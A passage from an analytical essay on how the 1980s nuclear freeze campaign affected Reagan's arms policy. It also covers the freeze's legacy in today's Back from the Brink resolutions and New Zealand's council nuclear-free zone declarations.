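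Reagan meanwhile questioned the movement's origins. In early October 1982 he told veterans' groups that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating honest supporters of peace. On 11 November, nine days after the referendums, he told a press conference that foreign agents had helped to instigate the campaign and that there was "plenty of evidence". When reporters challenged him, he cited two *Reader's Digest* articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, replied that FBI and CIA officials had found "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage, or manipulate" the movement. In March 1983 the government released a declassified version of the FBI's report, which supported Boland's account.

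In December Reagan claimed that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had been the first to propose a freeze, in February 1981. Hatfield had proposed one in the Senate in 1979, and Forsberg had published her *Call* ten months before Brezhnev spoke.

Reagan's suspicion had some basis. In *Struggling with The Bomb*, a critical study of the disarmament movement, former assistant secretary of state Ford (2025) describes heavy Soviet spending on peace groups that Moscow controlled, above all the World Peace Council. The Soviets also tried to steer independent groups. But Ford concludes it would be wrong to say Moscow ran the Western movement, "though it certainly tried".

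By late 1983 the White House had become better at countering the freeze movement. Before ABC broadcast *The Day After* that November, staff drew up 26 ways to respond to it. Gergen proposed asking how to prevent a nuclear war and presenting Reagan's policies as the only answer. Staff did not dispute the film's picture of such a war. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film. Volunteers answered the public's calls, the administration supplied six opinion pieces to newspapers, and a friendly lobby group held 110 press conferences the next morning.

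### What changed, and when

Supporters of the freeze credit it with five changes in what the administration said or did. The dates rule out some explanations for these changes, even without evidence from the documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1981 | Reagan offers the "zero option" on missiles in Europe and proposes strategic arms talks for 1982 |
| 2 March 1982 | Vermont town meetings vote on the freeze |
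| 10 March 1982 | Kennedy and Hatfield introduce their resolution |
| 17 April 1982 | Reagan says that a nuclear war "cannot be won" |
| 9 May 1982 | Reagan announces his strategic arms proposal at Eureka College |
| June 1982 | Strategic arms talks open in Geneva |
| 2 November 1982 | Eight states and the District of Columbia pass freeze referendums |
| 23 March 1983 | Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative |
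| October 1983 | Reagan talks to Shultz about eliminating nuclear weapons |
| December 1987 | The superpowers sign the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| July 1991 | The superpowers sign the START treaty on strategic weapons |

### "Cannot be won"

In a radio address on 17 April 1982 (Reagan Library 1982), Reagan told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you". He said that he, like earlier presidents, had had to recognise that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but many Americans had come to doubt that he believed it. In October 1981 he had said that a limited nuclear war was possible, and members of his administration had talked openly of winning one.

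Reagan spoke the day after Cavaney's memo advised against deriding freeze supporters and the day before Ground Zero Week, when people in 650 communities attended talks, vigils and film showings about nuclear war. Vermont had voted six weeks earlier. The timing fits very well with a response to the American movement as a whole, which the town meetings had helped bring to national attention. But Ground Zero Week and a Senate resolution gave the White House reason enough to reassure the public, even without Vermont's vote.

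The change was in official position, the second of the four levels of effect. On 30 May the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had drawn up its first strategy for fighting a long nuclear war (Santese). On 22 November Reagan said on television that prudent policies would lower the risk of war. In the same speech he made the case for more weapons, using charts to argue that "while the Soviet Union has raced, we have not" (Reagan Library, 1982).

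Still, others can hold a president to a line he often repeats. Reagan and Gorbachev included this one in their joint statement at the 1985 Geneva summit, according to 19FortyFive's *Quote of the Day By Ronald Reagan*, and it became a position both governments shared.

### The strategic arms talks

Reagan took office intending to build up America's nuclear forces before negotiating. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, concludes that pressure from the freeze led the administration to negotiate earlier than it had planned. The Congressional Research Service (1982) had reached a similar view in December of that year, writing that protest in Europe and America appeared "to have played a significant part" in moving officials from study to negotiation.

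Local American freeze votes did not cause the Reagan administration's decision to hold strategic arms talks. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the administration was already recasting the old talks as START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, in the summer of 1981. On 18 November, Reagan publicly proposed opening them "as soon as possible next year" (speech transcribed in Past Daily's *President Reagan and the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks*). By then the local votes had drawn almost no national coverage, and Santese finds that until the end of 1981 the White House worried more about the European movement than the American one.

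The freeze resolutions may have led Reagan to present his arms control proposal sooner. Santese traces his speech at Eureka College on 9 May 1982, where he first set out the proposal, to recommendations from the first meeting of the group that the White House had created to counter the freeze. Reagan was also addressing Congress, where members had introduced many arms control resolutions since March, and NATO governments, which wanted proof that he was willing to negotiate. The evidence for a link with the freeze is about as good as this subject offers, because the records come from the people who planned the speech, but it concerns only the speech's timing and presentation.

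The freeze did not influence the contents of the proposal. Five days after Eureka, Reagan signed a directive, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, that sought cuts in ballistic missiles, "especially ICBMs", the long-range missiles based on land. The Soviet Union had about 75 percent of its strategic warheads on such missiles, and the United States had 24 percent. The journalist Strobe Talbott suggested calling the talks STALL, and Ford points out that the first American offer would have allowed each side 110 of the largest missiles. Reagan could still have had all 100 of the MX missiles he wanted, which a freeze would have stopped, while the Soviets would have had to scrap most of their roughly 300 heavy SS-18s.

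### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House opened its second debate on the freeze, Reagan announced a programme of research into shooting down missiles in flight. He called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and spoke of freeing the world from the threat of nuclear war. The programme was named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and his critics soon called it "Star Wars".

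Several people close to the administration had recommended missile defence as an answer to the freeze. The physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that it would be "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze supporters. Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, predicted that a similar scheme would "undercut the freeze crusade". Santese also sees the speech as continuing the 1982 advice of McFarlane's group to show that Reagan shared the public's fear. The historian Frances FitzGerald argues that Reagan gave the speech mainly for domestic reasons, with his popularity falling and votes on the freeze and the MX approaching.

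None of this shows that the freeze was the main reason for SDI. Teller had wanted missile defences anyway and had an incentive to present them as the solution to the president's current problem. Santese infers the link from the speech's wording and timing, and calls it "plausible". The announcement surprised some of Reagan's advisers, including Shultz, whose department sat on the anti-freeze group, so it does not appear to have come from that group's ordinary work. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), about 80 percent of the text dealt with the need to rearm, which suggests that Reagan was at least as concerned with the defence budget as with the freeze. Peterson's description of SDI as "in part a response" seems right.

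Whatever Reagan's motives, SDI worked partly as co-optation. Reagan took the movement's goal, a world without the threat of nuclear weapons, and attached it to a new military programme instead of a freeze. Organisers found this hard to fight because SDI was only research and was harder to picture than a missile in a silo. The freeze campaign warned about it in fact sheets but held no public events on it in 1983.

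Reagan's SDI speech did not stop the House from passing the freeze resolution in May 1983, but it may have hurt the movement more over the following year. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984, and pollsters asked about SDI instead. Reagan then won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. The Soviet downing of a Korean airliner in September 1983 also hurt the movement by making it harder to build support for an agreement with Moscow.

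### Reagan and abolition

In the autumn of 1983 Reagan startled Shultz by suggesting that he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He began with the condition "If things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue". Wittner treats this as a president giving way to protest. "Remains an issue" does sound like a politician thinking about his voters, but "hotter" could refer to either the protests or relations with Moscow, which were terrible.

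The war scare that year is a possible rival explanation for Reagan's new tone in 1984, but not for his remark to Shultz, which came before it. Santese (2014), in *Tra pacifismo e ambientalismo*, recounts that the Kremlin misread a NATO exercise as cover for a real nuclear attack. Some historians believe that the episode frightened Reagan into seeking better relations. However, Santese dates the remark to October, and NATO held the exercise in November. In a 1984 speech, Reagan imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sharing a room with an American couple, Jim and Sally. The scare could help explain this new tone, as could the coming election.

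Reagan's own beliefs are a better alternative explanation. Peterson reports that in 1945, decades before anyone pressed him on the subject, Reagan was an actor who belonged to a group that wanted international control of atomic energy and the abolition of atomic weapons. Wittner replies that Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms control agreement that earlier presidents negotiated, so a private hope had evidently not governed his politics. Maar adds that Reagan left the details of nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control. Knopf thinks the freeze may have helped "tease out a latent streak of anti-nuclear sentiment". That would account for both his early belief and his delay in acting on it, though it would be hard to prove.

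By autumn 1983, local votes played little visible part. The main round of referendums had taken place a year earlier, and the protests were now mostly about the American missiles soon to arrive in Western Europe. In his *Radio Address to the Nation on Arms Control and Reduction* on 22 October, Reagan (1983) said of arms reduction that "No issue concerns me more". He would have made this sort of statement with or without the local votes.

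### The treaties

The INF Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, began as a reply to protesters in Europe. In November 1981, four months before Vermont voted, Reagan proposed the zero option, offering to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets removed theirs. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that Moscow would have had to give up 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy the American ones.

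Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* collects testimony from several officials who said they expected a refusal. Thomas Graham, of the government's arms control agency, called the offer "a formula for stalemate" that would allow the deployment to go ahead. Reagan recalled that the offer "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". On the evening of the announcement, Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the peace activist Mary Kaldor over a drink that the idea had come from the protesters' banners.

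The administration had borrowed a slogan to weaken a movement, and six years later it signed a treaty that put the slogan into effect. A symbolic demand can become policy in this way when officials offer it for show, the other side accepts, and backing out would be embarrassing.

Reagan's defenders give a different account. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons* presents the zero option as a serious plan that sceptics wrongly dismissed. Ford argues that the treaty came about because Reagan ignored the protesters and deployed the missiles in 1983, which gave Moscow a reason to trade away its own. This is a strong argument about why the Soviets agreed, but it does not explain why Washington had already publicly committed itself to zero. On that question, the officials' own testimony supports the protesters' side.

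START is much weaker evidence that the movement changed policy. Ford makes a similar argument about the MX, which the United States began deploying in 1986, five years before the treaty. *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the talks, goes further and disputes that Reagan changed course at all. It argues that American officials used the idea of "strategic stability", a balance in which neither side gains by striking first, to single out Soviet land-based missiles for cuts while leaving America's own accurate submarine-launched weapons relatively free. In this account, the 1991 treaty tilted the balance towards the United States, as officials had intended from the start. The article does give protest a role in how the administration presented its policy. It dates the new language of stability to a backlash against the build-up in the early 1980s, and argues that this language served to make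 existing policy acceptable at home and abroad.

### Wittner, Knopf and their critics

Wittner makes the largest claim, writing that the movement and Gorbachev "boxed in" Reagan and his successor, and that nuclear arms control has resulted "primarily" from citizens' campaigns around the world. His best evidence is the testimony of officials who disliked the movement and had no reason to give it credit. But the timing weakens his argument for the late 1980s. By the time Gorbachev took power in March 1985, the freeze had lost in the Senate and at the polls, and Peterson finds that it failed to influence policy during Reagan's second term. Any influence on the treaties had to come through promises Reagan had already made, or through Moscow.

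Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, combined case studies with a statistical analysis of when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. He found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of that willingness, after allowing for other factors. In a later summary, he adds that protest has little influence once negotiators start working on the details.

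How officials understood the demand also mattered. In the 1950s protesters asked for an end to nuclear tests, and President Eisenhower, who had preferred other ideas, eventually made a test ban the priority in arms talks. The freeze campaign's demand was just as specific, but in Knopf's view officials heard only a general demand to "do something" about nuclear war. Clark had used that phrase in his April 1982 memo. Once officials understood the demand that way, they could satisfy it with START or SDI.

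Ford objects that Knopf pays too little attention to the international situation. President Johnson put strategic arms talks on the agenda when, as Knopf concedes, there was no sizeable protest against nuclear weapons. Eisenhower accepted limits on testing only after American scientists had learned to test underground. In Ford's account, Reagan held out until the United States had caught up with Soviet deployments.

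These are good objections to the idea that arms control requires protest, or that protest shapes its terms, but they are weaker against Knopf's main point about Reagan. Ford himself quotes Knopf's finding that the administration thought it had to reverse the Soviet lead in intermediate-range missiles before entering new talks. Yet it opened talks on those missiles in November 1981 and on strategic weapons in June 1982, although the first new American missiles did not reach Europe until late 1983 and the MX was not ready until 1986. Reagan probably negotiated earlier than he wanted to because of pressure from frightened publics and allied governments.

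Both camps have a stake in the answer. Santese observes that former participants wrote most histories of the freeze, while conventional Cold War histories focus on governments and tend to leave out protesters. Knopf worked against the MX missile as a young man, Wittner was a peace activist, and Ford has negotiated for the government the protesters were trying to influence.

Their dispute is also about protest in general. Knopf's statistics do not separate town resolutions from marches or bishops' letters, so they cannot show what the local votes added. The best evidence on that question is still that the White House fought the 1982 referendums as though they mattered.

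### Pressure on one side only

Ford objects more broadly that the freeze was supposed to restrain two governments, but only the American one had to face voters. Protest could make it harder for a democracy to arm itself, but not for a dictatorship. A Soviet official once explained that "public opinion and official opinion are the same in our society". The physicist Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet critic of the arms race, spent the early 1980s in internal exile. Ford adds that the Soviet government understood its advantage and proposed a freeze at the United Nations just after deploying a new generation of missiles, when stopping would have suited it.

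In practice, American activists could lobby only their own Congress, and they lobbied it against American weapons. The Reagan administration planned a hundred MX missiles and ended up with fifty. Problems with the plans for basing the missiles explain much of that cut, and activists deserve only some of the credit, but no Soviet citizens' group could have brought about a similar cut in a Soviet missile programme.

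Wittner argues that the movement did influence Soviet policy through Gorbachev, who often met Western activists, including leaders of the freeze. In a 1988 interview, Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, physicians and "various antiwar organizations". According to Wittner, he followed activists' advice when he halted Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the Americans and agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe.

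Gorbachev risked nothing by praising Western peace groups in that *Washington Post* interview. But his advisers also described the movement's influence on his thinking as powerful, and his unilateral halt to testing required some military sacrifice. Ford would give more weight to the American build-up and to Gorbachev's wish to reform a failing system. These explanations can all be true, because a leader who needs to escape an arms race can use the ideas of people who have already worked out how to do it.

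The answer does not remove the objection, because it depends so heavily on Gorbachev. Brezhnev and Andropov heard from the same Western movement and kept deploying missiles. Gorbachev was also responding to arguments that scientists and activists made to him in person, and a Vermont town meeting had no comparable access to him.

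## What the freeze campaign left behind, and the nuclear weapons resolutions of today

Randy Kehler told WGBH in the later Reagan years that the freeze campaign had "clearly failed" in its goal of stopping the arms race within five years. But if the aim was to raise awareness and begin a citizens' movement that might win later, he thought it "an enormous success". Kehler had given years to the campaign and had reason to prefer the second measure. His favourable verdict holds only if the votes left behind people, skills and organisations that would not otherwise have existed.

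### What the votes asked of volunteers

Kehler's group gathered its signatures at supermarkets and shopping centres, then spent the summer and autumn of 1980 on house meetings, study groups, film showings and school talks, according to *Calling to Halt*, a chapter by the historian Bradford Martin. This took much time but little money. An organiser in another small state said volunteers there "substituted human labor and energy for a lack of financial capital".

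Getting the question to voters was harder in California. Nick Seidita heard about the Massachusetts result and decided, with his wife Jo, to put the freeze on the state ballot. They were first told that California law did not allow a ballot question about national policy. A lawyer friend helped them get around this by having the measure require the governor to write to the president with the result. The campaign needed more than 300,000 signatures and collected over 700,000.

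By then Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman, had brought in media consultants and direct mail. He also removed a clause about moving money from weapons to social needs, because polls suggested it could lose the measure close to 10 percent of voters. The freeze won California with about 52 percent, so keeping the clause might well have defeated it. But removing the clause also meant that volunteers going door to door no longer had to argue for that part of the cause.

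Groups elsewhere learned to fit the issue to local worries. The chapter in Lincoln, Nebraska, tied military spending to cuts in farm programmes, and the West Virginia campaign published a "Jobs with Peace Budget". North Carolina's campaigners collected 40,000 signatures, won over seven cities and the state house, and lost in the state senate by one vote. Dean Smith, the state's famous basketball coach, recorded television messages for them.

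### Growth without a membership list

The national campaign had a budget of about $40,000 in its first year, most of it from a few wealthy people around Boston and New York. It set up its headquarters in St. Louis, and Kehler was its first paid employee. After the Vermont town meetings of March 1982, donors and foundations rang him to ask where to send cheques and told him not to bother with a proposal.

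No reliable count exists of the campaign's chapters at its peak, because its own office could not keep track of them. Kehler says that by the time a list went to press, 15 to 100 more groups had made themselves known. Some people suspected the KGB of creating these groups, though headquarters often had not heard of them.

This makes it hard to credit the resolutions with building the movement. Groups that formed without help from the centre were mostly responding to the news. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from 9,000 members in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1985 without a wave of freeze referendums, and members explaining why they had joined often just said "Thatcher" or "Reagan". The local votes gave a new group something to do, with a deadline, but alarm would probably have built a large American movement without them too.

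The campaign also learned how little influence a win could bring. After the November 1982 referendums, which the White House had spent months trying to defeat, the campaign asked Reagan to meet a delegation that included at least one Catholic bishop and several scientists. After repeated calls, it received a form letter that thanked the group for supporting the president and said he was too busy to meet.

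### The 1984 election and after

Journalists declared the freeze finished after the New York march of June 1982, again after the referendums and again after the House vote of May 1983. Kehler agrees that the coverage had dried up by 1984, but says the campaign went into that year's election with more money, local groups and endorsing councils than ever.

Campaigners put some of that capacity into the 1984 election. The Omaha chapter, for example, ran "freeze voter" workshops. Kehler met Walter Mondale, questioned him, and thought "He's with us", but then saw him hedge in front of general audiences. Kehler thought Reagan came out of the debates looking like the peace candidate. About a month after Reagan's landslide, the campaign's national conference drew its largest attendance yet, but Kehler dates the real decline in the campaign's influence from Mondale's defeat.

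Martin thinks the campaign should have held out for its whole demand. Instead it did a lobbyist's job, breaking the freeze into "bite-sized pieces" that Congress might accept. He also thinks it was too polite. Because it had no militant wing, politicians could ignore the moderates without fear of facing a more troublesome group. Some campaigners left to found American Peace Test, which practised civil disobedience at the Nevada Test Site, according to Waging Nonviolence. But a militant wing might have lost the campaign the support of towns that had voted for both Reagan and the freeze.

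In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, a disarmament group founded thirty years earlier, to form an organisation that later became Peace Action. Peace Action (2019) described itself as the country's largest peace and disarmament organisation, with over 100,000 members and nearly 100 chapters in 34 states. The campaign therefore left behind a lasting organisation, though SANE had also contributed members. Kehler had spoken of thousands of local groups, and even if he exaggerated, most evidently did not last as disarmament chapters. By the late 1980s many of their members were trying to stop American aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government.

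### Back from the Brink

Back from the Brink, the campaign that most closely repeats the freeze, began in 2017. It asks councils and legislatures to endorse a five-point platform: a verifiable agreement among nuclear-armed states to eliminate their arsenals, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, an end to the president's sole authority to launch them, taking missiles off high alert, and cancelling the plan to replace the whole American arsenal.

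The current campaign shares people and places with the freeze movement of the 1980s. Its co-founder Ira Helfand, a doctor in Northampton, Massachusetts, told the Athol Daily News (2026) that he had campaigned against nuclear arms since 1978. Northampton and nearby Montague, in the same part of the state as Kehler's first ballot question, have both endorsed the campaign's platform. The Union of Concerned Scientists launched the campaign with Physicians for Social Responsibility, according to its *New Hampshire Residents Sign Petitions Sent to Presidential Candidates*. The physicians' group had distributed a film that Californian volunteers showed in 1982. But Helfand was already campaigning before the first freeze vote, so the votes did not bring him into the movement.

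Back from the Brink (2026) reports that 78 cities and towns and eight state legislative bodies had passed its resolutions by April 2026, and that it had 25 local hubs. In September 2021 the count was 53 municipalities and six state bodies, according to Common Dreams' *Over 300 State and Local Leaders Call on Biden, Congress* (2021), so the campaign has added between five and six municipalities a year. The freeze campaign had the support of more than 370 city councils within four years of Forsberg's *Call*.

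In Congress, Representatives Jim McGovern and Jill Tokuda introduced a matching resolution, H. Res. 317, in April 2025, and Senator Edward Markey introduced S. Res. 323 that July. By September 2026 the two resolutions had 70 supporters between them, and the campaign wanted 20 more by the end of the year, according to Back from the Brink's *Congressional Week of Action 2026* (2026). All the sponsors listed in Back from the Brink's *Support Our Congressional Resolutions* are Democrats except Bernie Sanders, an independent. The freeze, by contrast, had a Republican senator as co-author and won 202 votes in the House at its first attempt. The campaign calls its resolutions an organising tool and describes a strategy that will take years.

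The sponsor list offers a rough check on whether local endorsements lead members of Congress to sign on. Both houses of California's legislature have endorsed the platform, but only 12 of the state's 52 representatives and neither senator had signed by July 2026. In Maryland, where neither house had endorsed it, five of eight representatives and both senators had signed. Vermont's whole delegation had signed, also without a state endorsement. Town endorsements in those states may have helped, but how liberal a member's voters are probably explains more.

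On 31 July 2026 a state senator filed the Massachusetts Senate's *Resolutions to call on the congressional delegation to support the treaty* (2026), which the Senate then passed. It urges every member of the state's delegation to co-sponsor the two resolutions in Congress. Nine of the eleven had already done so, the most recent in May, so only two remained to be persuaded. The text is worded as a statement from the whole legislature, but the state House sent it to a committee on 6 August, according to LegiScan's *MA S3247* (2026).

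The text also claims that Massachusetts "played a leading role in ending the nuclear arms race" by adopting a freeze resolution and encouraging other states. The evidence from the Reagan years does not support a claim that strong. But the belief is part of the freeze's legacy, because it gives today's legislators a precedent to cite when someone objects that nuclear weapons are not their concern.

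### The Cities Appeal

Local resolutions have spread further abroad. In August 2018 Baltimore and Los Angeles passed Back from the Brink resolutions that supported the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that bans the weapons. According to Physicians for Social Responsibility's *New ICAN Cities Appeal Inspired by PSR’s Work in American Cities* (2018), these votes inspired the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which had won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, to invite cities worldwide to ask their governments to join the treaty. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group, has an obvious interest in claiming this influence, but the timing fits its account.

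ICAN's *Annual Report 2025* counts 1,070 cities and municipalities, including 86 that joined that year. Among them are Paris, Berlin, Rome, Canberra and Washington, according to nuclear-news' *Ending the nuclear arms race starts with cities doing their part* (2026). None of the five national governments has joined the treaty. ICAN lists France and the United States as nuclear-armed, Germany and Italy as hosts of other countries' nuclear weapons, and Australia as endorsing nuclear weapons. Ghana, which ratified the treaty in 2025, and Kyrgyzstan, which signed it, are on none of those lists and so had much less to give up.

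The best sign of movement is in Italy. After ICAN and its partners briefed an Italian parliamentary committee in 2025, the opposition Democratic Party introduced a resolution asking the government to engage with the treaty. This changed the party's official position, not the government's, and ICAN credits the briefings and its work with the press and students rather than the votes of Italian cities.

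### What national policy did meanwhile

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally answered a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. President Trump said he wanted a better treaty. His officials wanted one that covered Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, and one noted that the United States could deploy weapons it held in reserve. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, budget cuts had also left fewer officials able to carry out a successor treaty.

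Other decisions also went against the campaign's platform. In autumn 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discussed whether this meant nuclear explosions or only missile tests, and later statements from the vice president and defence secretary did not settle the question. In August 2026 the Arms Control Association published a post whose title, *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance*, summed up the new direction.

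There were also steps the other way. By October 2026 the administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, which Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, attribute to concern about Beijing's arsenal and the lack of arms control with Russia. In November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met and repeated that nuclear war is neither feasible nor desirable, according to Cabello (2026), in *¿Hacia una nueva era nuclear?*. Reagan said much the same in April 1982, six weeks after Vermont voted. No comparable wave of local votes preceded the 2026 statement, which suggests that leaders can have other reasons for saying this.

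Congress paid more attention to nuclear weapons that winter. Two Senate committees held hearings, and Democrats introduced resolutions calling for a follow-on agreement. Liang links this interest to the end of New START.

### Why the method has drawn less attention

One explanation is that people are less afraid. Helfand says nobody wanted to think about nuclear weapons after the Cold War, though he believes the danger is now greater than it was then. The early history of the freeze supports the view that fear matters. In March 1981 sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire passed freeze measures, and the national press took little notice. A year later about 160 Vermont towns did the same and made national news. The administration's talk of war and the European marches came between the two votes.

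However, greater danger does not always bring in more supporters. More than 300 state and local officials signed a Back from the Brink letter in 2021, but just over 250 signed a similar one in April 2026, during a war in Iran. Some of their constituents may have been as frightened as people were in 1982 but had other things to protest.

The lack of mass marches today probably explains less. About three-quarters of a million people gathered in Central Park in June 1982, but Vermont had made the freeze national news three months earlier, so the march sustained the coverage. European marches may have helped start it, and today's American campaign has no comparable marches to build on.

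The electoral threat that today's campaign lacks also came later in the freeze's story, but it may be the main reason Washington stayed interested. The 1982 referendums showed members of Congress how many of their own voters supported a freeze. Back from the Brink has worked mostly through councils and legislatures, whose votes are weaker evidence of public opinion. Many of these votes are unanimous, including those in Los Angeles and Salt Lake City and at the United States Conference of Mayors in June 2025. Kehler remarked that when people think a non-binding vote matters, opponents turn up too. In a non-binding Massachusetts referendum on a nuclear power plant, the utilities outspent their critics ten to one.

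The design of the campaign matters too. The freeze asked both superpowers to do one thing, which made it hard to call one-sided. Back from the Brink asks for five things, and the United States could do four of them alone. Its votes also come a few at a time, so they have not given reporters one large event to cover. In more than eight years it has won over fewer than half as many towns as backed the freeze in Vermont on a single day.

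## Nuclear-free zones in New Zealand and Britain

While American freeze campaigners were asking the two superpowers to stop building weapons, councils in New Zealand and Britain passed symbolic resolutions declaring their own areas nuclear-free zones. The councils objected to nuclear weapons on their territory, but they had no power over defence and could not keep the weapons out. By the end of 1982 more than 60 percent of British people lived in such a zone, and by 1984 so did 61 percent of New Zealanders. New Zealand went on to ban nuclear ships by law, while Britain took in American cruise missiles and ordered new nuclear submarines.

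### Larry Ross and the local declarations

Larry Ross, an American-born engineer who had gone into advertising, was living in Montreal during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He considered buying a $4,000 fallout shelter, but according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A native New Yorker leads New Zealand's antinuclear crusade*, he spent the money moving his family to New Zealand, which seemed the country most likely to survive a nuclear war. In January 1981 he founded the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone Committee, which he ran from his home in Christchurch on donations and sales of stickers, posters and badges.

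In 1980 George Armstrong and Andrew Beyer began asking New Zealanders to declare their homes, workplaces and churches nuclear-free, put up a sticker and then press their local council to do the same, according to the Disarmament and Security Centre's *Nuclear Free Zones Campaign*. Maire Leadbeater, a leader of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), recalled asking people to declare "your house, dog, car and boat" nuclear-free. Robie (1986), in *Challenging Goliath*, credits such declarations with giving activists a manageable goal. Devonport, the Auckland suburb where the navy has its base, became the first council to declare itself nuclear-free in March 1981, and Christchurch became the first city to do so in 1982.

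Ross thought it was better for a council to refuse at first, because campaigners then had to talk to people on their doorsteps. Auckland's councillors considered the question three times before agreeing.

Nelson, a small port city, also refused at first. The Prow's *The Path to Nuclear Free Nelson* recounts that 700 people petitioned the council after an American destroyer visited in October 1980, and that a committee voted not to send the matter to the full council. Seventy volunteers then went door to door, and more than 60 percent of the people they approached signed a new petition, with little difference between richer and poorer areas. The campaigners also ran film shows, debates and cake stalls. Students at one girls' school apparently voted 281 to 161 to declare it nuclear-free, after a councillor, Seddon Marshall, told them they were too young to understand the issue.

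In August 1983 the campaigners brought the council more than 9,000 signatures. The mayor moved the declaration the next month, and only Marshall voted against it. In the preamble, the council conceded that it had "no legal capacity" to control nuclear weapons and acknowledged New Zealand's obligations to its allies. Afterwards the local peace group wrote to a parliamentary committee on disarmament, citing the support for local zones and asking for a national one.

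By the 1984 election, 86 councils had made declarations, covering 61 percent of the population. The Press' *Increase in nuclear weapon-free zones* (1986) put the total at 104 councils and 72 percent in December 1986, after Dunedin passed a declaration on its third attempt. By October 1987, with the national law already in force, there were 105 zones, still covering 72 percent. Most of these figures come from Ross's committee, which wanted them to be high, but they are consistent with one another, since Robie gave 66 percent in September 1986 and Dunedin added 6 points.

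### From the snap election to the 1987 Act

New Zealand's Labour Party opposed nuclear ship visits before local councils began declaring their areas nuclear-free. The Labour government elected in 1972 kept nuclear ships out and sent frigates to support protest yachts near Moruroa, where France was testing nuclear weapons. When the conservative National Party won in 1975, Prime Minister Robert Muldoon welcomed the ships back. He saw their visits as part of ANZUS, the defence treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

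In August 1983 Bruce Beetham, the leader of the small Social Credit Party, introduced a nuclear-free bill. The same month, Ross's committee delivered a petition with about 49,100 signatures, according to The Press' *Nuclear petition delivery* (1983). That was modest for New Zealand, where 333,000 people had signed a petition against nuclear power in 1976. Labour MP Richard Prebble then introduced his own bill. Two National MPs backed it, but it failed by one vote, according to Capie's *Nuclear-free New Zealand*.

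Marilyn Waring was one of the rebels, and Muldoon's majority was too thin to survive many defections. On 14 June 1984 he called an election for the following month. Mintrom and Thomas emphasise in *New Zealand's economic turnaround* that he hoped to catch Labour off guard, so Waring's rebellion may have been partly a pretext.

Labour won 56 of the 95 seats. Robie counts four of the five competing parties as supporters of a ban, including the New Zealand Party, a new breakaway group on the right. Labour, Social Credit and the New Zealand Party took about 63 percent of the vote, but many people must have chosen them for other reasons, such as Muldoon's wage and price freeze or his decision to let a South African rugby team tour in 1981. Labour won only 43 percent, while National and the New Zealand Party together won 48. Because each seat went to the candidate with the most votes, the split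 on the right probably helped Labour a great deal.

The new prime minister, David Lange, was less committed than many in his party. The United States had a policy of neither confirming nor denying that any ship carried nuclear weapons, so New Zealand could not find out by asking. Lange looked for a compromise that would let in ships his own officials judged were not carrying nuclear weapons. Late in 1984 the Americans agreed to send the USS *Buchanan*, an older warship with conventional engines. New Zealand's officials thought the ship was unlikely to be carrying nuclear weapons, although its anti-submarine rockets could be fitted with nuclear warheads.

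Lange did not tell his cabinet about the proposed visit before he left for Tokelau, a group of remote Pacific islands where nobody could reach him. On 24 January 1985 the party's president, Margaret Wilson, met three backbench MPs, including the future prime minister Helen Clark. They agreed that the policy should exclude any ship "capable of carrying nuclear weapons". Labour's national executive endorsed this wording the next day. When Lange returned on 28 January, his cabinet was already using it, and he was, as he said later, "in a minority of one". The government refused the ship. In February the United States ended most military and intelligence cooperation with New Zealand.

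On 4 June 1987 New Zealand's Parliament turned the ban into law by 39 votes to 29. The Act banned nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships. Earlier governments had relied on policy statements, but according to Capie, supporters wanted a law because National was promising to rejoin ANZUS and would find a law harder to reverse. Capie adds that many activists doubted that Lange and some of his colleagues would keep the ban.

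### How much did the declarations contribute?

The Disarmament and Security Centre, which belongs to the same peace movement, says the campaign "contributed strongly" to the national ban. But Capie's study has about one sentence on the local declarations. The campaign probably had less influence than the Centre claims, and a little more than Capie's brief mention suggests.

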